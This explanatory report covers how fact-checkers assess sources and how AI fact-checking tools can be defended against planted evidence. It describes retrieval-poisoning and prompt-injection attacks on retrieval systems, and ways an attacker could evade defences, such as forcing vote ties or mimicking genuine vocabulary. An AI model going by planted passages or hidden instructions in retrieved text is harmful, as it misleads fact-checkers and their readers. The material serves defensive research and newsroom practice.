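Searching made Aslett's participants, who were members of the public, more likely to believe false news. Professional fact-checkers search differently. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten of them with ten academic historians and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Everyone evaluated live websites without AI while thinking aloud.

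### Three tasks on the open web

In the first task, participants judged two articles about bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, an association of 64,000 children's doctors. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In the second task, participants looked at minimumwage.com, which warns against raising wages. The site lists a research institute as its owner. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute, but neither of their websites mentions the firm. In the third task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teachers' job protections in California. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

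| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Share who traced minimumwage.com to the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to name the lawsuit's funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
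| Average score for the sources behind that name (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All ten fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable, while 60% of the students chose the College. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name and reading on Wikipedia why it had split from the Academy. The fact-checker then returned to the article and recognised that its advice against singling out any group was partly about gay pupils.

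Eight of the historians also left the page, but seven of the ten never looked into the organisation behind it. Its name, logo and scientific appearance often persuaded them. Most also commented on the references at the bottom, generally as a reason to trust the article. Citations raise trust in unchecked AI answers in much the same way.

The students were quickest to name the lawsuit's funder, but some took the name from a campaign site without checking it. Fact-checkers read through the search results before clicking on any, and then confirmed the name elsewhere. Speed and accuracy went together in the first two tasks but not in this one.

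The exact scores mean little with only ten fact-checkers, but the gaps in the first two tasks are very large. Other professionals can have the same skill. Two of the historians searched much as the fact-checkers did, and McGrew later found in *Internet or Archive?* that both historians and fact-checkers searched successfully on a contentious historical question.

### Planted pages that survive a background check

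Lateral reading works because a site's owner controls what is on the site but usually not what other people have written about it. The College chose its own logo, motto and references, but not what the *Boston Globe* reported about it. Lateral reading would also have helped with the invented figure for deaths in the Tisza river, because anyone who looked up the Pravda site that Claude cited would probably have found several reports about the network.

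The habit helps much less when the search results come from the same people as the page. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com but typed its name as separate words, and every result came from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got more useless results, and gave up. Nobody had planted those results to stop her, and a better search would have found independent reporting. But if an adversary has planted several pages about a new claim, even a skilled searcher may find nothing else.

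All the organisations in the study had existed for years, and other people had already written about them. A fact-checker may distrust a site registered last week because it has no such record, but small honest publishers often have none either.

Looking up the publisher can make a false page seem more reliable. When Endless Mayfly's operators imitated The Local, a search for The Local would have confirmed that it was a real news site, and only the web address would have shown that the page was a copy. Wikipedia's reputation also makes a false sentence there seem more reliable. At least two of the fact-checkers went to Wikipedia early in a task. One of them then confirmed the funder's name in the *Washington Post*, which would have caught a false name on Wikipedia.

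### What counts as evidence in a newsroom

For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. The interviewees wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics, original footage or the person who made the claim. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation".

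This preference protects them against a lot of planted evidence. A page that falsely attributes a figure to Human Rights Watch is a secondary source, and a checker who looks for the original report will find that there isn't one. The preference offers less protection against forged originals, such as the altered documents in *Tainted Leaks*. Reading primary sources can also be a slow way to answer a simple question. One historian in the lawsuit task spent nearly three minutes reading the original court filing, which never mentioned Welch.

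Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, describe how two British fact-checking teams worked in late 2021. They had planned to observe the teams, but the pandemic limited them to eight interviews, so their findings describe what people said they did. One team, Full Fact, generally began with documents. The other, at a mainstream news organisation, always tried to speak to an expert, preferably several, because it wanted to attribute conclusions to someone else and remain impartial.

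Phoning an expert gives a fact-checker evidence that an attacker could not have planted online, provided the expert is genuine. One interviewee warned about lobby groups with misleading names, such as one that sounds concerned about the climate but represents coal producers. Journalists in a hurry also return to the same few sources because those sources are easy to read and likely to confirm what the journalists already think. A fact-checker at the news organisation wanted software to recommend sources that other articles had used often in the past month. That would save time but also promote any front group that had already fooled a few reporters.

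At Full Fact, at least three people see each article before publication, and a reviewer repeats most of the writer's work, including gathering the evidence. How much this helps against planted evidence depends on where the reviewers look. Suppose each of three people has a 30% chance of missing a planted source. All three will miss it about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if they work independently, but that could rise to close to 30% if they all read the same links from the same tool.

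Three of the people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed had stopped checking some claims because they couldn't find enough information, which is what someone hiding evidence would want. Others thought it was worth publishing that a claim was unproven, along with whatever evidence they had.

### What fact-checkers ask for and what tools show them

The interviewees wanted a tool to show how it reached its verdict in terms a journalist would use: the sources it had checked, the search terms, the reasons for choosing each source, the exact passage that supported the verdict, and anything it had failed to find. Seven of the ten also wanted to know where the tool came from and, in particular, what data its developers had trained it on.

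Most of the fact-checkers didn't want a technical explanation. An American journalist had received a link to a 20-page academic paper about deep learning and couldn't follow it. Some found confidence scores little more helpful. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker wanted to know the reason for any doubt, for example that the tool had relied on a scientist with several retracted papers. But an Indian fact-checker who was half sure that an image was AI-generated felt more confident after a detector classified it that way too.

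Research systems at the time mostly explained only the verdict, by highlighting words or summarising the evidence. They also tended to rely on secondary sources and to assess each document separately, whereas fact-checkers compare documents with one another. Newer tools come closer to what the interviewees wanted. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that its developers designed with a panel of journalists and fact-checkers. It is part of a browser extension with over 140,000 active users. The user submits a link, and the tool analyses the website's domain and looks for signs that a machine wrote the text. Information about the domain helps the user work out who published a page. Signs of machine writing are less useful, because whether a page is true doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it.

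AI assistants now routinely give links and often quotations, which covers part of the list, but they are worse at reporting gaps in the evidence. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) tested an automatic checker with 22 people assessing data-based articles. The checker labeled a claim unverifiable in only one of 79 verdicts, and never did so for the one claim that the dataset couldn't settle.

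Even a tool that met every request could pass on a planted source. The American journalist said she would click on each source and use the material if it contained what the AI attributed to it. A planted page would pass that test, though she and her colleagues would presumably also ask who had published it, since source credibility came up repeatedly in the interviews.

The same applies to replication, which all ten considered important when explaining their work to readers. Some avoided paid software so that readers could repeat every step. Readers who do so can confirm that the fact-checker reported the steps honestly, but they will reach the same planted page.

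Several interviewees ran an image or video through more than one AI tool when they doubted the result, and ten of the 22 people who used the automatic checker took agreement between tools as a reason for confidence. Relying on agreement is sensible if the tools fail for different reasons, but two assistants that both search the web may have found the same false page.

### How professionals do when the machine is wrong

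Fewer experiments have studied professionals than the public. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 27 journalists and 406 online workers to judge news items before and after seeing the verdict of a simulated AI system. Written explanations improved the online workers' performance but not the journalists'. Explanations could also lead the online workers to trust the system blindly when it was wrong.

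The journalists may have been harder to persuade, or may already have known what the explanations told them. But with only 27 journalists, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The explanations were also written by people, which made them better than what most tools could produce at the time.

Another experiment gave 24 American journalists breaking-news scenarios and a fallible deepfake detector. The journalists tried their usual methods first, such as calling established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran short of time or hit another obstacle, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024). They were more thorough with videos that could have a large social or political effect. A few relied on the detector too much, especially when it confirmed their first impression. A deceiver could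 exploit this by planting evidence that supports a story the reporter already believes.

Professionals also disagree about what is true. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged claims from AI answers about politics. Their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed far more (0.83) on what type of source an answer had cited. Much of the disagreement was about how strict to be, for example whether the evidence justified saying that "most states" held a view.

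A senior fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the specialists had called true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one answer included the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The specialists had been instructed to mark ambiguous claims as true, so not all of these were mistakes, but in some cases they had missed details that the AI detected.

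None of these studies tested professionals with a false source planted for their tool to retrieve. Results from the public can therefore suggest what could go wrong, but probably not how often. Fact-checkers have better search habits, colleagues who review their work and a reputation to lose, so they should accept a smaller share of wrong verdicts than the 65% in Si's experiment. But a well-written false passage looks no different to a professional, and investigating its publisher still takes time. Reuters published the false story about the World Cup in Qatar even though it had experienced journalists and editors.

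### Eighty-two photos overnight

Micallef, Armacost and colleagues (2022) reported in *True or False*, from interviews in 19 countries, that fact-checking was still largely manual. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, argues in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) that this has changed. One evening in November, he gave an AI agent 82 photos from X and let it work overnight. By morning it had nearly finished a written check of each one, with links.

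One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent noticed green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would not go on sale until June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. Another photo showed the wrestler John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt.

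These checks are impressive, and it would be hard to get planted evidence past them. Anyone can compare the two photographs of Cena, and the game's release date comes from a company announcement made long before the fake. Fact-checkers who complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave wrong answers about public figures were using far weaker systems.

But Caulfield chose the examples and gives no error rate for the other checks. The agent couldn't read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so Caulfield added that test by hand to a couple of the checks. Many of the 82 checks drew on older fact checks, as human fact-checkers often do. That saves work, but the agent must then tell a real fact check from an imitation such as War on Fakes.

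Caulfield writes that the output "requires human validation", but it isn't obvious what that involves for 82 reports. The three checks in the article contain 18 links, or six each. At that rate, the 82 reports would contain about 490 links, and opening each one for a minute would take about eight hours. Investigating unfamiliar publishers would take longer. The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study took an average of three minutes and 25 seconds to trace minimumwage.com to the firm behind it. Doing this for one source in each report would add nearly five hours.

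In Full Fact's review, a second person gathers the evidence again. Reading the reports and investigating only what seems wrong would be much faster, but it would not repeat that work. Irons and colleagues had members of the public do a small version of this faster review, checking five finished answers for each article. Those who were given an AI's explanations accepted more of the wrong answers.

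Errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer. In tests of four models from spring 2026, Wilde and colleagues found at least one false claim in 8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers, the lowest share of the four. Each answer contained about 14 checkable claims, so a reviewer with 82 such answers would have about 1,140 claims to check, with roughly ten false ones spread over seven answers. Source quality would not reliably show the reviewer which answers to doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 cited better sources on average than GPT-5.5, but 41.1% of its answers contained a false claim. The AI judge used in the tests was sometimes too strict, so the true rates may be lower. The test questions were also about politics, not photos.

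Caulfield predicts that every fact-checker will be supervising work like this by the middle of 2027. That is plausible for well-funded newsrooms that work in English, but the date is probably too early for the profession as a whole. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that his organisation couldn't afford the paid versions of some tools, and that most AI tools didn't understand African accents. Arab fact-checkers also lost access to Full Fact's software for lack of money, and better models will not solve the problem of cost by themselves.

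## Defences and how well they work

A reviewer with nearly 500 links to check needs the software to keep out some of the planted evidence. But researchers have published far more attacks on fact-checking software than defences. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, lists 53 attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) reports that fewer than a quarter of them have a matching defence. Another survey, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), describes current defences as insufficient against several kinds of tampering, including some that need only one document.

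### Giving each passage one vote

An AI assistant normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so one false passage can change the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, had a language model answer the question from each passage separately and then combined the answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used a majority vote. Answers to open questions are harder to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Everest" and "Everest is the highest". For these, the software counted how many answers contained each keyword and wrote a final answer from the common keywords.

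Suppose a tool retrieves five passages about a false claim, and an adversary has planted two of them. Both planted passages support the claim, so the result depends on the three genuine ones.

| The three genuine passages | Votes for "refuted" | Votes for "supported" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three refute the claim | 3 | 2 | Right |
| Two refute it and one doesn't address it | 2 | 2 | Tie |
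| Two refute it and one supports it by mistake | 2 | 3 | Wrong |

Xiang and colleagues prove that planted passages can't change the result if the top answer among the genuine passages beats the runner-up by more votes than there are planted passages. With two planted passages, the lead must be at least three, so if only three passages are genuine, they must all agree. If the tool retrieved ten passages and only two were planted, three genuine passages that refuted the claim would be enough, even if the other five didn't address it.

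This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. The answer may still be false, however, since the genuine passages may all repeat the same honest mistake. The tie in the table also shows how planting and camouflaging could work together. An adversary who had planted two passages could force a tie by removing the relevant fact from just one of the three genuine ones.

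Xiang and colleagues tested the method on questions about recent news, using ten passages from Google Search. When they planted one passage of false information, a small model, Mistral-7B, gave the attacker's answer to 80% of the questions. With the keyword method, that fell to 15%, and the share of right answers rose from 16% to 72%. The formal guarantee covered only 38% of the questions, so a better attack might have succeeded on many of the others. The defence made the model about 1.2 to 3.7 times slower, but this delay is small compared with the minutes a person needs to investigate a source.

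Voting fails when the planted passages outnumber the useful genuine ones, as they may in a data void. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't work out the right answer from such passages alone. In the *Fact2Fiction* experiments, planted text made up 64.8% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved, so a vote among those passages would probably have favoured the attacker.

If each website gets one vote, five websites with the same owner would get five votes, and Schlichtkrull notes that false documents from different sources often cluster together. An obvious improvement is to trace passages to their origins and allow one vote per origin, but an adversary could disguise the connection with different owners, wording and publication dates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, describe a dataset that links 638 claims to 11,313 pieces of evidence and 4,120 publishers, which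 could help researchers test this defence, although they don't report such a test.

### Looking for passages that don't fit

Another approach is to discard suspicious documents before the model writes its answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it keeps the one with higher-ranked search results.

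The paper's main proof applies only when the number of documents is large and the adversary has planted no more than a fifth of them. A second proof covers any share under half, but requires a perfect contradiction detector. The detector the paper used was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

A genuine passage that doesn't address the claim is a problem here too. It contradicts neither side, so it could be grouped with either the two planted passages or the two remaining genuine ones. The two possible groups would each have three members, and the search ranking would break the tie. That helps if the search engine ranks reliable sites first, but hurts if the adversary has invented a distinctive phrase that brings up the planted pages first.

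Contradictions among the planted passages could also expose them. In the attack on the claim about *Soul Food*, the false sentences agreed that Columbia Pictures had released the film but gave three different years. Shen and colleagues' system compares answers, so it would probably miss this if someone asked only which company released the film, because all three answers would be "Columbia". Checking the surrounding details could catch it. But an adversary can avoid contradictions by writing all the passages from one consistent set of invented facts. Honest reports of a breaking story also often contradict one another.

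Qazi and colleagues use a filter called GLAD, which needs less computation and doesn't have to interpret the answers. For each claim, it compares 20 retrieved sentences by their meaning and vocabulary, and discards the ten that fit least well with the rest. It removed 70–86% of the planted sentences, which is less impressive than it looks because discarding ten at random would remove about half of them. An older defence, RAGDefender, had been about 94% accurate against cruder attacks but caught only 27–38% of these fluent ones.

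The GLAD filter improved the verdicts. On the harder of two collections of claims, tampering reduced the system's score from 0.27 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GLAD brought it back to 0.24. GLAD made almost no difference when there was no attack, so a newsroom could leave it on. However, the researchers tampered only with the evidence used to train the system and tested it on clean evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well GLAD would protect a fact-checker whose search results contain planted pages.

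The attackers in the experiment also knew nothing about the filter. Qazi and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about it could write passages that matched the vocabulary of the genuine evidence. In a data void, the filter might help the attacker by removing a single correction because it didn't match the many planted pages.

### Arguing both sides

One possible defence is to have a system search for evidence both for and against a claim, rather than accept the claim as soon as it finds any support. Wang and colleagues tested a method called RAFTS, in which a model writes arguments for and against the claim before reaching a verdict. They compared it with three other methods, giving each the same three documents per claim. They then replaced one, two or all three documents with genuine articles in which a decisive detail, such as a date, a name or a drug dose, had been changed. The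 six possible verdicts ranged from "true" to "false" and included "uncertain", so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Method, using GPT-5.4 | No altered documents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model once | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Argue both sides, then decide (RAFTS) | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Split the claim into facts and check each (SAFE) | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
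| Assess the evidence in several stages (STEEL) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Arguing both sides did much worse than asking the model once, probably because the method produces an argument for the altered document even when the other two contradict it. With a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy fell less sharply, from 49.8% to 31.5% with one altered document, but that was still worse than asking once.

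The verdicts were less wrong than the drop to 9.2% suggests. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, RAFTS fell from 82.5 to 61.4 out of 100. Many verdicts probably moved only part of the way, for example from "false" to "half true". Such a shift is still useful to an adversary, since the "credibility baiting" attributed to Operation Overload is also meant to produce a mixed verdict.

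No method was consistently robust. STEEL, for example, still got 42.8% of verdicts right when all three documents contained hidden instructions, but only 6.3% when all three had altered facts. A vendor's claim that its product resists prompt injection is therefore little reason to believe that it resists planted evidence. The more elaborate methods also used more text. On clean evidence, DeepSeek used about twice as much per correct verdict when arguing both sides as when asked once, and about four times as much when checking each fact separately.

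These results concern software. A person who sees both sides may do better. Si's participants did better with both sides than with ChatGPT's usual explanation when that explanation was wrong, but worse when it was right. Both arguments in that experiment drew on genuine passages.

### Background checks on sources

A well-written false passage can pass every test of its content, so some researchers have tried to automate checks on its publisher. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) describes software that searches for a publisher's owners, funding, political leanings and past errors, and writes a short summary. This resembles the lateral reading that fact-checkers do.

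Eleven researchers tried the summaries on questions for which Google had returned two conflicting sources. They rated the difficulty of deciding which source to trust at 1.95 with the summaries and 2.88 without them, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). They also rated GPT-4's answers as less misleading when the model had received a summary of its source. The study didn't measure whether the researchers answered the questions correctly. All of them worked on related technology, so they may have been unusually good at using the summaries.

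The best version of the summaries included only about 26% of the facts in reports by volunteers at the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and contradicted about 6% of them. Three of the ten summaries Schlichtkrull examined did not mention that fact-checkers had found false stories on the site being described, which is probably what a reader would most want to know.

Newer models haven't done much better. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) tested eight models on 200 news outlets, giving them a stored collection of nearly 22,000 web documents. The models' summaries contained 24–30% of the facts, with error rates of roughly 5–11%. The scoring method is imperfect, since even the human-written reports in the earlier study scored only 84% when compared with themselves, but that can't explain scores as low as 30%.

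In Schlichtkrull's later experiment, accurate source warnings reduced the share of misleading documents that models passed on from nearly 90% to 15%. Automatic summaries this incomplete would probably help less, and would be least useful for a week-old site, about which there may be nothing to find.

An adversary could also plant the background information. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that the sources used in a background check need checking too, as do the sources used in that second check, and so on without end. A newsroom has to stop somewhere, such as at publishers its staff already know. The fake reference sites and think tanks that the Social Design Agency proposed could have made one another look credible to anyone who relied on unfamiliar publishers.

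### Warnings that interrupt

Even a good background check helps only if someone reads it. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) asked 40 students to look up facts on Google. Half saw a small warning beside a search result. The other half saw a full-page warning after clicking the result and had to dismiss it to read the page.

Students clicked on the result in 33 of the 40 cases with the small warning, and 13 of the 20 students shown it didn't realise they had seen a disinformation warning. With the full-page warning, they continued in only 18 of 40 cases. All 20 noticed it, but seven thought it was about a virus or some other kind of harm.

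In a follow-up, 238 online workers visited another source in 86% of the rounds with a full-page warning and 19% of those without one. The wording hardly mattered, and a warning that said only "This website is dangerous" worked about as well as the one people understood best. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people may simply have been avoiding an inconvenience, which would mean the warning changed what they did without helping them judge the page.

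That inconvenience could still be worthwhile for a fact-checker if it leads to a better source. In the experiment, the other search results came from different news outlets, but in a data void the next result may belong to the same adversary. The software also needs a rule for when to interrupt. It could interrupt whenever it can't find independent information about a publisher, but this would affect many small honest publishers too. Some of the students already distrusted such warnings because they had seen false alarms.

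### Thinking before seeing the verdict

A tool can also make people think about a claim before it influences them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

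| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced their overreliance on the AI, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Thinking first made no real difference to accuracy across all the meals. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so a newsroom could choose the one its staff found least annoying. People found these versions more complex, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on some measures.

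Buçinca and colleagues used a task in which people could see the food for themselves. A fact-checker looking at an obscure claim may have no useful first opinion, or may form one by reading the planted passage. It might help more to ask them, before the tool shows its sources, what evidence would settle the claim. Someone who had written "the original Human Rights Watch report" would be more likely to notice that the tool had found only a Pravda page. Neither Buçinca's experiment nor Kaiser's involved an AI fact-check or planted evidence.

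### What an origin label proves

Origin labels are meant to show where a file came from. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A camera, editing program or publisher attaches a signed record to a file, and software can later check who signed it and whether anyone has altered the file since.

A valid label can show that a video came from a particular broadcaster, but not that the video's claims are true or that a photographed scene wasn't staged. Someone who publishes a false article under their own name can sign it as easily as an honest publisher can.

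A missing label proves very little, because many genuine files never had one and others lose theirs when people upload or copy them. If BR24 signed all its videos, a missing signature on the one about the stolen tropical fish would be a reason for suspicion, but only for viewers who knew about this practice. An adversary can also copy the look of a label, much as Operation Overload put VIGINUM-style codes on its fakes, so fact-checkers have to verify the signature with software they trust rather than rely on a visible symbol.

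### Rules for newsrooms

Newsrooms can adopt most of their defences without new software, but there is little evidence of how well these work. The rule that a story needs two sources, for example, is valuable when the sources are independent but can mislead when one adversary has supplied both, as the earlier calculation with three agreeing sources showed. A stricter version would require at least one source that the adversary couldn't have planted online, such as a phone call to the organisation named in the claim, using a number the newsroom already has.

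Tracing sources to a common origin is also standard advice. A checker can look for the earliest version, compare unusual wording and see whether the articles cite the same document. Ten articles that lead back to one Telegram post count as one source for the claim. A careful adversary can hide the connections, and tracing them takes time, so it makes most sense for claims that someone has an obvious reason to target.

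A quicker defence is to check whether another organisation has already investigated the claim. Schlichtkrull calls earlier fact checks a "highly effective" source for debunking and recommends searching a database such as Google's Fact Check Explorer. This method can't help the first person to check a new claim.

Some practical evidence supports sharing suspicious requests, because warnings among fact-checkers in southeast Europe seem to have helped them ignore Operation Overload's emails. However, nobody ran a controlled comparison, and the emails were easy to recognise once people had seen a few. Warning others about planted web pages would be harder, because each page may concern a different claim and reach only one newsroom. A useful warning would include the page's address, the claim, the date and a saved copy, since an adversary may delete the page, as Endless Mayfly's operators did.

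Atanasova and colleagues advise journalists not to report isolated fakes from Operation Overload without explaining the wider campaign. An article about the method can prepare readers for the next fake and avoids giving each invented story its own headline. But it still gives the operators publicity, which is a reason to follow ISD's advice and publish such articles sparingly. No one seems to have compared how readers respond to articles about the method and articles about single fakes.

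### Testing the software and the person together

None of these studies tested the whole process, in which an adversary plants evidence, a tool retrieves it and a fact-checker decides what to publish. The *GPE* dataset would be a good starting point for such a test because it varies how many documents are false while keeping the claims the same. A fuller test would add professional fact-checkers and randomly assign them to work without the tool, with the ordinary tool, or with the tool and a defence. Each group would judge the same claims, some with clean evidence, some with planted evidence and some with camouflaged evidence.

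A test of a defence needs a comparison group that works without the tool. In the nutrition experiment, making people think before they saw the AI's suggestion looked successful compared with showing it at once, but when the AI was wrong, people did better with no AI. The test should also include an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it, because RAGDefender did much worse against a kind of attack its designers hadn't expected.

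Besides the final verdict, the researchers should record how confident people were, whether they looked beyond the displayed passage, how long they took and whether they would have published. They should offer "I need to do more research" as an answer, as Warren's experiment did, and then let people who choose it do that research. Someone could play the press officer whom a careful fact-checker would phone.

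Tests must also include ordinary claims, because a defence can cause more errors than it prevents. In the earlier example of a newsroom with 1,000 claims, the tool was wrong on 12 of the 20 targeted ones. A defence that corrected half of those errors but lowered accuracy on the 980 ordinary claims by one percentage point would prevent six errors and add about ten. The newsroom might still use the defence if errors on targeted claims did more damage, or might turn it on only for disputed subjects.

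Such a test would need more people than most newsrooms employ, so several organisations would have to take part. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in how often fact-checkers accept planted verdicts takes roughly 100 independent judgements in each group, by the usual statistical standards. Judgements from the same person aren't fully independent, so ten fact-checkers judging ten claims each would not be enough.

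The researchers could run the test on a private copy of the web so that no false page reached the public. If the test used real claims, participants would draw on what they already knew. Invented claims would avoid this, but the researchers would then have to add realistic independent pages about the invented people and organisations, because otherwise nobody could expose a fake by reading about its source.

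People check more carefully when someone is watching, as Kim's participants did. A newsroom could therefore get a more realistic result by occasionally adding a false passage to its tool's private evidence during ordinary work, much as companies send their staff harmless phishing emails. Staff would have to agree to the tests in advance without knowing the dates, and an editor who knew about each test would have to stop the resulting fact-check from being published.
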